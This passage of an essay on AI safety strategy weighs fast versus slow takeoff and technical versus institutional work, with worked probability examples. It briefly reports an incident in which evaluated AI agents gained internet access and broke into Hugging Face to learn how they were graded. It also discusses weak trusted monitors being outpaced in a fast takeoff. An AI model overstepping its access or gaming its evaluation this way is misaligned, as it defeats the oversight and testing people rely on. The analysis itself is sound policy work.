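The 5% estimate is a weak point. If planning for slow takeoff would gain 20 points when slow takeoff happens, it beats an expected gain of 0.6 points only if slow takeoff is more than 3% likely, and hardly anyone can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% one.

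### Log odds and probability

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

Raising the probability of success from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits of log odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.58, even though the first gain is one percentage point and the second is ten. Within a single world, the choice of measure doesn't matter, because whatever raises the probability of success also raises the log odds. The two measures can rank options differently when the gains occur in different worlds.

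Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and the chance of success is 1% in a fast takeoff and 50% in a slow one. A technical project would raise the chance of success in a fast takeoff to 2%, and an institutional project would raise it in a slow takeoff to 60%.

| Project | Success if fast | Success if slow | Average probability | Average log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2% | 50% | 26% | −2.81 |
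| Institutional | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | −3.02 |

Averaging log odds favours the technical project, although humanity is less likely to survive if people choose it. The technical project has the better average log odds once the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 37%, but it gives humanity a better chance of survival only when that probability is above about 91%. Somebody who wants humanity to survive should therefore average the probabilities, and convert the result to log odds afterwards if at all.

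Log odds are still useful for judging one step in a long series. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000 and ten successive projects each double them, which raises the chance of survival to about 51%. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds nearly 17, but the final result would be the same if the projects were done in any other order. A community that judged each project by its immediate effect on probability might never start the first one. However, if the other nine projects never happen, the first is worth only 0.1 points.

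Log odds also make it easier for people with different outlooks to compare their judgments. An optimist who puts survival at 80% and a pessimist who puts it at 1% may agree that a discovery has doubled the odds. The optimist's estimate then rises to 89% and the pessimist's to 2%.

*Success without dignity* rejects the pessimism Yudkowsky started from. It argues that things could go many different ways, which is when extra effort is most valuable. If so, ordinary work in likely scenarios may raise the chance of success by several percentage points instead of a fraction of one, and few unlikely routes could match that.

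### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky had already objected to plans that assume a hopeful event will happen just because everyone would be doomed otherwise. He called such assumptions comfortable improbabilities. His practical complaint was that people don't stop at one. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that it would doom them and assume it away too.

Planning around an unlikely route to success, whether technical or political, can lead people to stack one convenient assumption on another. Someone who has given up on technical work might assume a slow takeoff, then a competent legislature, then cooperative rivals. Someone who has given up on politics might assume that alignment is easy, that the laboratory that solves it is ahead of the others, and that its managers will use the solution. If each assumption has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that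 all three hold is less than 3%. Yudkowsky thought that people could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption once at most. He expected the survivors to be people who had kept facing the real situation and were ready to use good luck when it came, probably in a form nobody had predicted.

Ladish accepted the danger but distinguished a comfortable improbability from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, so a person can reasonably choose one of them and work on it even if the others will probably fail. For example, if every plausible route to safety requires a way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, a researcher can work on detection without assuming that it will be easy or that the other parts of the plan will succeed.

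It is reasonable to distinguish work that every route to success needs from work that only some routes need, but the value of both still depends on the chance that the plan's other conditions are met. If the rest of the plan has a 10% chance of succeeding, raising the chance of working detection by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the chance of overall success. Work that every route needs does have the advantage of remaining useful when a particular route closes. But it is harder to decide what every route needs, because someone attached to a treaty may believe that every route requires one, and someone attached to an alignment method may believe the same of that method.

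Some readers of Ladish's essay doubted that a warning would stop people from deceiving themselves. Ladish answered that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. One conversation is weak evidence of how a slogan affects a whole field, and Ladish acknowledged he didn't know how large the effect was.

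### The outs nobody has noticed

Joe Collman made a different objection in the comments on Ladish's essay. A Magic player can work out which cards would win the game, but nobody can list all the ways AI development might turn out well. The known outs may be a small fraction of the total, and some may not be outs at all. A person who pursues them may destroy other outs without noticing. Collman's example was gaining much more time, which many people would count as an out. People can easily think of ways to gain time that have very harmful side effects, and these look rational to anyone who has silently assumed that no other route exists.

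Small harms can change which option is better. If pursuing the out with a 5% chance and a 20-point gain lowers the chance of success in the other 95% of worlds by just 0.42 points, it is worth no more than work that adds 0.6 points in a likely scenario. A campaign for slower development might do that much damage if it made laboratories' own safety staff unwilling to talk to governments. So might a technical group that opposed all regulation to protect a favoured laboratory's lead.

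Ladish replied that finding outs (unlikely routes to success) is hard whatever slogan people use, and that in most worlds where humanity succeeds, somebody probably found outs and played to them. Another reader pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people with dangerous plans would outweigh many with good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought people drawn to rash plans are usually bad at carrying them out.

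Two other commenters pointed out ways in which the card game is a poor guide. The first noted that any win in Magic is better than any loss, so what a player sacrifices to win hardly matters. With AI, a drastic measure that causes a great deal of suffering may be justified if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but may not be if it improves them by only 0.02%. The second noted that one of the outs may be that the threat is milder than it looks. In that case, sensible general-purpose work is usually better than a gamble, because the situation was never hopeless.

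The same difference undermines some of Wizards of the Coast's advice, which tells players who can't see an out to complicate the game in the hope that something unexpected happens. A losing player has nothing to lose by this, but people who add confusion to AI policy could make a recoverable situation worse.

### A test for a proposed out

People can check whether an out deserves their effort before they commit to it:

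1. Estimate what the best ordinary project would add to the overall chance of success. The out has to be better than this figure, and it is close to zero only if the position is nearly lost.
2. Write down everything the plan needs, including the out itself. Give each condition a probability that assumes the earlier ones have held, and multiply them.
3. Multiply the result by the number of points the work would add if all the conditions held. Count only the improvement, and leave out success that would have happened anyway.
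4. Subtract the harm the plan would do if any condition failed, multiplied by the probability of that failure. If the harm could be large and nobody can estimate it, look for a different plan.

Suppose a funder is considering a programme to train AI inspectors and thinks a slow takeoff has a 20% chance. In a slow takeoff, the government has a 50% chance of creating an agency to employ them, and the agency then has a 60% chance of getting access to the laboratories. The chance of all three is 6%. If the inspectors would then raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the programme's expected gain is 0.6 points before counting any harm. Lobbying for it might annoy the laboratories and lower the chance of success by 0.1 points in the other 94% of cases, which would leave an expected gain of about 0.5 points.

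If the best available technical project is worth 0.4 points, the funder should narrowly prefer the inspection programme, which is better only if the probability of a slow takeoff is above about 17%. A colleague who puts that probability at 15% should fund the technical project, unless the inspectors would also be of some use in a fast takeoff.

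## The case for concentrating on fast takeoff

Some AI safety researchers would aim most effort, mainly technical effort, at an early, fast takeoff. This can make sense even if that scenario isn't the most likely one, provided an extra researcher would make a much bigger difference there than in a late or slow takeoff. One argument concerns who will be working on the problem when takeoff happens, and another concerns why work on early scenarios generally has more effect. Neither argument settles whether that work should be technical.

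### Who does the research

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed changes what people already worried about AI should do. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes more obvious than it is now, so companies and governments have no new reason to act, and the people already worried do most of the safety research that ever gets done. In a slow takeoff, powerful AI causes visible trouble for years and industry does much of the research. Those already worried should then look for neglected problems, such as those that companies have no commercial reason to solve.

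Some made-up numbers show how strong this argument could be. Suppose the people already worried contribute 1,000 researcher-years before the critical moment, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Everyone else adds 250 in the fast case and 9,000 in the slow case. The totals are 1,250 and 10,000, so with logarithmic returns an extra researcher-year is worth eight times as much in the fast case. Someone who thought a slow takeoff five times as likely as a fast one should still focus on the fast one.

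David Krueger replied that other people already do much of the alignment research. If he is right, the fast case is less neglected than it looks. Adding 4,000 researcher-years of existing outside work to both totals raises them to 5,250 for fast takeoff and 14,000 for slow, which cuts the fast case's advantage from a factor of 8 to about 2.7. If slow takeoff were five times as likely as fast, it would then deserve more attention. The objection is weaker if most of the outside research makes products more obedient and polite but isn't relevant to catastrophic failures, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as alignment research.

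The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that a slow takeoff would give clearer warning, because ordinary training can hide a problem without solving it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works similarly. Engineers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, so if the raters consistently overlook some kind of mistake, training favours that mistake. This can happen with weak models too, so extra years with them don't necessarily help.

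Other problems take a long time to appear even when nobody hides them. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and showed no obvious fault in the laboratory. People discovered the harm only after decades of widespread use. A five-year takeoff would be slow by the standards of AI forecasting but too short to reveal a problem like that.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord predicts the opposite. He thinks that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible, which could help the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence. He and Wentworth may both be right, but about different failures. A model that breaks into a company's network is hard to miss, but one that gives persuasive wrong answers to questions nobody can check may never cause a scandal. A slow takeoff would therefore lead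 industry to work on the first kind of problem and leave the second almost as neglected as before.

In the example above, suppose the worried minority works only on hidden failures, and only a tenth of other people's research addresses them. Hidden failures then receive 1,025 researcher-years in a fast takeoff and 1,900 in a slow one. An extra researcher-year spent on them is worth only about 1.9 times as much in the fast case as in the slow one, so the choice of problem matters more than the choice of scenario. Wentworth's objection weakens the case for concentrating on fast takeoff but strengthens the case for technical research on failures that ordinary testing misses.

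### Research that needs calendar time

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the idea that technical work could wait if takeoff were slow, because nobody knows how long safety research will take. Even a long takeoff is too short if the research takes a year longer. Most of the researcher-years may well come during takeoff, when many more people are interested. But arguments need time to mature and evidence needs time to accumulate, so a hundred people can't necessarily do in a month what ten people could do in ten months.

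Suppose takeoff begins in five years and an alignment method takes eight years to develop. If takeoff is slow and lasts another five years, researchers who start today finish two years before it ends. If they wait until the danger is obvious, say three years from now, they finish a year too late. Early technical work can therefore decide the outcome even if everyone is certain that takeoff will be slow.

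The example also counts against concentrating on fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts six months, the eight-year project fails even if it starts today, because only five and a half years remain. Any project that needs between five and a half and ten years is useful only if takeoff is slow. Concentrating on fast takeoff means giving up such projects, unless unfinished work has some value.

Byrnes added that a correct solution achieves little until everyone with a large enough computer understands and applies it. General acceptance can take decades, as it did for evolution and plate tectonics. Somebody suggested a faster precedent, the recognition that machine-learning systems can be biased, which became nearly a consensus in about five years. Byrnes thought people in that case agreed that a problem exists but not on what to do about it. He wanted something closer to bridge building, where engineers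 everywhere follow established rules and the law requires them to.

How long it takes companies to accept a solution depends partly on the solution. Byrnes uses the idea of an *alignment tax*, the extra time, money or compute needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one that does the same task. Companies might all accept an extra 1% of training time, but they are much less likely to accept a hundred times the compute and three more years of testing. Reducing the tax is technical work that helps at either speed. In a fast takeoff it lets a careful laboratory stay ahead of a careless one, and in a slow takeoff it makes it easier to persuade many companies to build safe systems.

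### Greenblatt's case for early scenarios

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin used for the DIAL distribution, agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines. His forecasts give about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring more to other experts would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but he doubts that this changes much.

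Someone who works only on the first two and a half years is betting on scenarios with a 25% chance. That is the best choice only if work on those scenarios has more than three times the average leverage of work on the other 75%. Someone who works on the whole five-year period needs only a slight advantage in leverage, because that period has a 50% chance.

Greenblatt writes about timelines, but his argument bears on takeoff speed because early takeoffs are more likely to be fast. In addition to the reasons given earlier, Forethought notes that AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Improving software is the fastest of these feedback loops, and AI will probably automate it first.

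**Neglectedness.** Cotton-Barratt and Greenblatt both expect a problem that arrives early to have received less work than one that arrives late. Forethought agrees that if AI came later, governments and philanthropists would have more time to notice the risk and increase their spending, but it points out that the safety community's own resources would grow too. The effective altruism community, from which many of the field's funders and researchers come, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. In Forethought's short scenario, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and its medium scenario is set in 2035. Over the eight years between them, that growth would multiply resources by between two and six.

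Growth of that size could cancel a threefold leverage advantage, but only for resources that people can save. A funder can invest a million dollars and spend the proceeds in 2034, but a researcher can't save this year's work, although training a student comes close. Forethought therefore finds that people who can do direct work now have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated fairly soon, whereas funding has more leverage later. It calls the analysis a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

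Safety work is easier to target if takeoff comes soon, because the present leading companies will probably build the critical systems with methods much like today's. Researchers can test their ideas on models that resemble those systems, and policy staff know whom to persuade. A researcher who prepares for 2040 has to guess the method, the company and perhaps the country. This seems to be Greenblatt's strongest reason, and it applies especially to technical work that depends on the details of how engineers build and train models.

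Greenblatt thinks that short timelines are more dangerous and that most kinds of work achieve more in dangerous worlds. The second claim stops holding when success is very unlikely. Doubling the odds of success adds 17 percentage points to a 50% chance, but only about 2 to a 95% chance and 1 to a 1% chance, so work achieves no more in a nearly hopeless world than in a nearly safe one. Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument depends on his views about how high the risk is and which work is most useful.

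Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well otherwise. It estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more in its medium scenario than in its short one, mainly because an early takeoff makes a handful of people more likely to seize power. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the medium scenario would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the short one to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to achieve the larger reduction. The estimate depends on political judgments, such as how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments had more influence over it.

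**Concreteness.** Greenblatt expects people to think better about problems that feel close and practical than about distant, abstract ones. He offers only his own judgment as support, but the claim is plausible. A team that has to protect next year's model soon finds out whether its plan can work. Ord rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, but he grants in the interview with Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

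### Does the work transfer?

Greenblatt's last reason is that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if timelines turn out to be long, and the reverse is less often true. If so, concentrating on early scenarios wastes little effort when those scenarios don't occur.

Suppose work aimed at an early takeoff is worth 1 if takeoff comes early and 0.8 if it comes late, while work aimed at a late takeoff is worth 1 if takeoff comes late and 0.3 if it comes early. If both scenarios are equally likely, early-focused work is worth 0.9 on average and late-focused work 0.65. Early-focused work is worth more on average whenever an early takeoff is more than about 22% likely. Greenblatt's estimate of 25% for the next two and a half years would be enough, even if early-focused work had no advantage in neglectedness or targeting.

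He gives no figures for transfer, only his impression that it works better in one direction in practice. Forethought partly supports him. Direct work on short-timeline problems builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But some work aimed at later scenarios can't be postponed without loss. Forethought's examples of slow projects include outreach to students and building an AI safety community in China, and a funder who starts either ten years late can't recover the lost time.

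*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* challenges the other half of the claim. Even a research agenda that is far from complete could be useful in an early takeoff, because it could give AI-assisted researchers or the first autonomous AI researchers a starting point. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. If late-focused work kept 70% of its value in an early takeoff instead of 30%, the break-even probability would rise from 22% to 40%. The argument assumes that the AI systems are competent and honest enough to continue the research.

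Work aimed at short timelines can also do harm if timelines turn out to be long. In reply to Greenblatt, a reader said that Anthropic and other AI companies justify building frontier models by saying that powerful AI may come soon and that careful people should be in the lead. If that belief speeds up the race, it does harm in every scenario. Greenblatt thinks people who focus on short timelines should consider such harms but that they are usually small, which is more plausible for an interpretability project than for a new AI lab.

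The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that a general focus on short timelines is a mistake if much of the effort should go into making the future better once humanity has avoided disaster, and if such work has more leverage when AI comes later. He currently rejects both premises but is very unsure of them. Forethought accepts the second.

### From fast takeoff to technical work

None of Greenblatt's reasons applies only to technical work. An official who drafts emergency rules for today's leading companies also has a concrete target and few others doing the same work. Forethought suggests that policymakers, as well as researchers, should perhaps focus on shorter timelines. Fast takeoff favors technical work only if institutions will be too slow and technical methods won't be. The assumption about technical methods is less certain than it may seem.

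Most engineering relies on trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this loop works for alignment, so people who want to reduce the risk should study the worlds where it fails. Fast takeoff is one of his examples, because the first system whose capabilities rise suddenly has to be right on the first try. This is a strong reason to worry about fast takeoff, but also a reason to doubt that ordinary technical methods would help there, since most of them depend on the loop. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response, asks whether people could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it reliably accepts correction. Even so, it describes building a superintelligence of this kind as reckless and likely to fail.

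Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly depends on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps while compute, research effort and other inputs rise gradually. Under this assumption, Google DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and find mistakes before the next. It can also prepare for the next few steps in capability rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI.

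They allow for some surprises, as long as these are rare and limited to narrow skills, and no model goes from useless to reliable at a task in a single step. The evidence up to 2025 mostly supported their view. They cite a study that predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much compute. They also looked for tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to more than 90% accuracy, and found only a few. In the two cases they describe, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more.

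Shah and colleagues, however, assume that AI capabilities improve continuously relative to inputs such as research effort, and make no assumption about how quickly this happens in calendar time. They consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop. Research effort would then rise along with capabilities, so their assumption would still hold, but people would have very little time to react.

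In the earlier example of accelerating progress, each doubling of capability takes 20% less time than the one before, falling from six months for the first to about two and a half for the fifth. A safety team that needs three months to test a model, find the cause of a failure and correct it can just keep up through the fourth doubling. During the fifth, the next generation arrives before the team has finished with the last. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, progress would still be continuous, but the team would fall behind at the third doubling, which would last only six weeks.

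Shah and colleagues argue that AI systems must take over more of the safety work so that it speeds up along with everything else. Whether they can do so safely is a question about automated alignment research. Without such help, a plan that relies on repeated testing fails in a sufficiently fast takeoff because people can't finish a round of tests in time. A plan that relies on legislation fails for much the same reason, although legislating takes longer than a round of tests.

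A fast takeoff also directly weakens some technical safeguards. Forethought says the most viable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring them or producing training signals. If capabilities rise rapidly, the strongest model people have had time to trust may be far less capable than the one it has to monitor.

Only some technical work is therefore among the best fits for a fast takeoff. Shah and colleagues concentrate on "anytime" measures, which a developer can quickly add to its current way of building models. They leave out slower research, such as the mathematical theory of agents and formal proofs of safety, although they think it deserves investment. Monitoring systems, access controls and security for model weights are useful on the day takeoff begins if engineers have already installed them. A promising method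 that still needs ten rounds of experiments is much less useful.

Even a finished method protects only the laboratories that use it. Shah and colleagues describe technical measures as only part of what is needed and call governance "equally if not more important". If one developer blocks dangerous uses and another doesn't, a malicious user can switch to the second. Restraint by a careful company may also achieve little if a careless one races ahead. A short takeoff leaves less time to persuade other developers, so any agreement to use the method has to be in place before takeoff begins.

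This affects the worked example, which assumed that a unit of technical work is worth 3 in a fast takeoff. Suppose half of that value came from rounds of testing that nobody would have time to run. The unit would then be worth 1.5, while a unit of institutional work, which keeps a quarter of its value in a fast takeoff, would be worth 1. With constant returns, the two kinds of work would be equally valuable overall if the probability of a fast takeoff were about 86%, up from 60%. Even if all of Greenblatt's reasons are correct, someone who accepted these values would need to be very confident of a fast takeoff before putting everything into technical work.

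## The case for putting institutional work first

Two groups would put institutional work ahead of technical work, for nearly opposite reasons. One expects AI to change the world over decades, or thinks harm comes mostly from how people build AI into their organisations. The other expects superhuman AI soon, doubts anyone will know how to control it by then, and wants governments to be able to stop companies from building it.

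### Harm that arises in use

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objected to how companies and governments were setting safety priorities. Large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models and was planning an AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

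This argument does not depend on how long takeoff lasts. A hospital might use a model to suggest treatments. The model may be harmless while doctors check every suggestion, but dangerous once the hospital has dismissed half the doctors because the model seemed to work. Engineers who test only the model would get the same results in both cases.

Lazar later co-organised a meeting, in November 2023, to bring together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, he concluded that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. So Lazar seems to want a different kind of safety research more than a smaller technical budget. Someone could agree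 with him and still not know whether the next million dollars should go to interpretability or to an audit agency.

### Gradual change and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed the economy. Their main policy recommendation is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

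Narayanan set out the reasoning again in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* A new capability goes through four stages before it changes the economy. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, some people start using the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He expects this last stage to take decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years.

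Accuracy scores also don't show how reliable an AI agent is. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a business can use it for those, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, including whether agents behave consistently and whether they can tell when they have failed. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Businesses may therefore have good reasons to hesitate to adopt agents.

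If AI spreads this slowly, governments can mostly deal with it through ordinary lawmaking. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended that approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They compared resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means restricting what companies may release so that most people can't get dangerous capabilities. They think nonproliferation gains a few months at most, because publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Keeping capabilities scarce for longer would require licensing new models, limiting models that anyone can download, and continually expanding the government's powers.

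Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could have gained the most, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find flaws and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids use AI in the same way. Against biological attacks, they recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not the attacker used AI.

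They admit that governments have done little of this. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all three. An order restricting AI companies needs only the executive branch. Resilience may therefore be harder to carry out than restriction, even though it sounds more moderate.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI safety researchers largely saw the incident as a failure of alignment, while security professionals largely saw it as a company neglecting basic precautions.

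Narayanan and Kapoor think both communities have a point. Methods that engineers already knew would have prevented the break-in, but agents are improving, and control will keep up only if people invest in it. They would spend on research into controlling more capable agents, turning known methods into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how AI companies run themselves as a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

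Much of that spending is on technical work. Their programme is institutional mainly because they doubt that companies will use its results without pressure from liability law and outside standards. They also distrust plans that rely on alignment alone. In the keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned, so policy should prevent it.

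### If takeoff is fast after all

The argument from slow adoption is weakest where an AI system can do harm before anybody adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a business to use AI. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the same is true of loss of control. The agents were still under evaluation, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks made no difference.

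Narayanan told the conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because many obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for instance, need trials that can involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. The need for trials is a good reason to doubt that automated AI research would quickly cure cancer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would quickly produce dangerous AI hackers, because a system can practise hacking inside a data centre. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project also disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly.

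Because Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, they see no need to plan for the world that might follow it. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, takes them to mean that laws against catastrophic harm from human-level AI would be premature because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. Waiting is sensible if the next stage leaves time to prepare for the one after it, but a six-month takeoff probably wouldn't.

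The original essay also describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, but it doesn't give the probabilities a funder would need to divide money between scenarios. In the earlier worked example, somebody who gives fast takeoff a 20% chance, and assumes institutional work would then be worthless, values technical work at 1.4 and institutional work at 3.2. Institutional work still comes first, but if returns are logarithmic, about 30% of the effort should be technical. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right to put institutions first even if fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, as long as somebody else prepares for it.

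### MIRI's case for a halt

Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, spent most of its history on alignment research and began moving towards policy and public communication in 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out its current position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think AI systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, and that nobody knows how to give such systems goals compatible with human survival. By default, they expect humans to lose control of these systems, probably leading to extinction.

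They distinguish a *Halt* from an *Off Switch*, which people often confuse. A Halt is a worldwide stop to the development and deployment of frontier AI until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which could take decades. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a Halt possible, such as the ability to monitor large collections of AI chips. People who think a Halt would be a mistake today could still support an Off Switch, in case they change their minds.

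Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other possible responses to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development everywhere. Light-Touch is close to the present, with private companies developing AI with little government interference. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects. The table gives their ratings of the risks, where "lock-in" means that something like a global dictatorship becomes permanent.

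| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgments come from people who already favour a Halt, and they assume each scenario can be made to work. The top row shows the risk after countries have agreed to a Halt and enforced it, so it excludes the chance that they never agree or that the agreement collapses.

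This case for institutional work depends on alignment research progressing more slowly than AI itself. A fast takeoff makes that more likely, so the case doesn't require a slow one. Governments also don't have to react during takeoff if they have built the Off Switch beforehand and are willing to use it in time.

### More time or more alignment research

Some people go further and argue that the next researcher or dollar should go to lengthening timelines instead of to alignment. They think alignment is unlikely to be solved in time at the present pace, and that too few people are working on gaining more time. Their argument is only about additional resources, so they can still support continuing alignment research.

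The way companies approach alignment gives some support to the pessimism about it. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, argues that a civilisation solving the problem deliberately would, unlike ours, have safety standards like those in aerospace or cryptography, and would not rely on early AI systems to solve it. He also thinks that AI organisations sideline pessimists and promote reckless optimists, and that if alignment succeeds under these conditions, it will be by luck.

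Accepting all of this doesn't require funding delay. Dickens's complaints are partly about institutions, but he also wants deeper work on technical philosophy, which somebody has to do. Delaying takeoff would give researchers and legislators more years to prepare, but it wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slower once it began.

### If restraint is politically out of reach

Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt AI "if and when there is political will to do so". Their plan's weakest point is its dependence on that will. Someone who thinks alignment research is unlikely to succeed has a reason to consider political work, but that doesn't make the political work any easier. The earlier warning about comfortable improbabilities applies here too.

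Suppose a Halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, and a ten-million-dollar campaign would raise its chance from 1% to 1.5%. The campaign would reduce the expected risk by 0.15 points. If spending the same money on alignment research would reduce it by 0.2 points, the research is the better choice, even for someone who thinks alignment will probably fail. In practice, hardly anyone can estimate a half-point change in the chance of a global treaty.

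How well a Halt could be enforced depends partly on computer chips. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks compute gives governments significant leverage, because frontier AI needs huge amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. They may be considering different tasks. Once someone has published a dangerous model, people can copy it without a large data centre. Training a much more capable one still takes many thousands of advanced chips, although Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. So a Halt could plausibly delay new capabilities for a while, but it would do much less about those already in circulation.

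The other obstacle is that rivals may not trust each other. Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate this problem because they assume that each country gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither races. A country that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too, since winning would lower the risk from 60% to 50%. But if it is sure the rival will hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

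These figures also show how much trust holding back requires. If avoiding extinction is all that counts, and a country that races always wins, then holding back is safer if the rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. Governments also care about who is in charge afterwards. If survival under the rival's leadership is worth half as much as survival under one's own, and a shared outcome three quarters as much, the rival must be more than about 63% likely to hold back for doing so to be the better choice. Neither threshold matters to a government that doesn't believe in the risk of extinction, and Carlsmith admits that such a government might race regardless.

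But Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. That shows what countries can do when they recognise a threat, but the Allies were already under attack. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, Soares and a growing number of experts in Silicon Valley called for a global agreement to slow AI development after the Hugging Face incident. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the same incident by calling for liability, better control methods and organisational standards.

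### Building the brakes and continuing the research

Carlsmith takes an intermediate position. He wants a serious effort to give governments and companies the option of slowing down, which he calls "building the brakes". But he disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to more or less abandon technical work and campaign for restraint.

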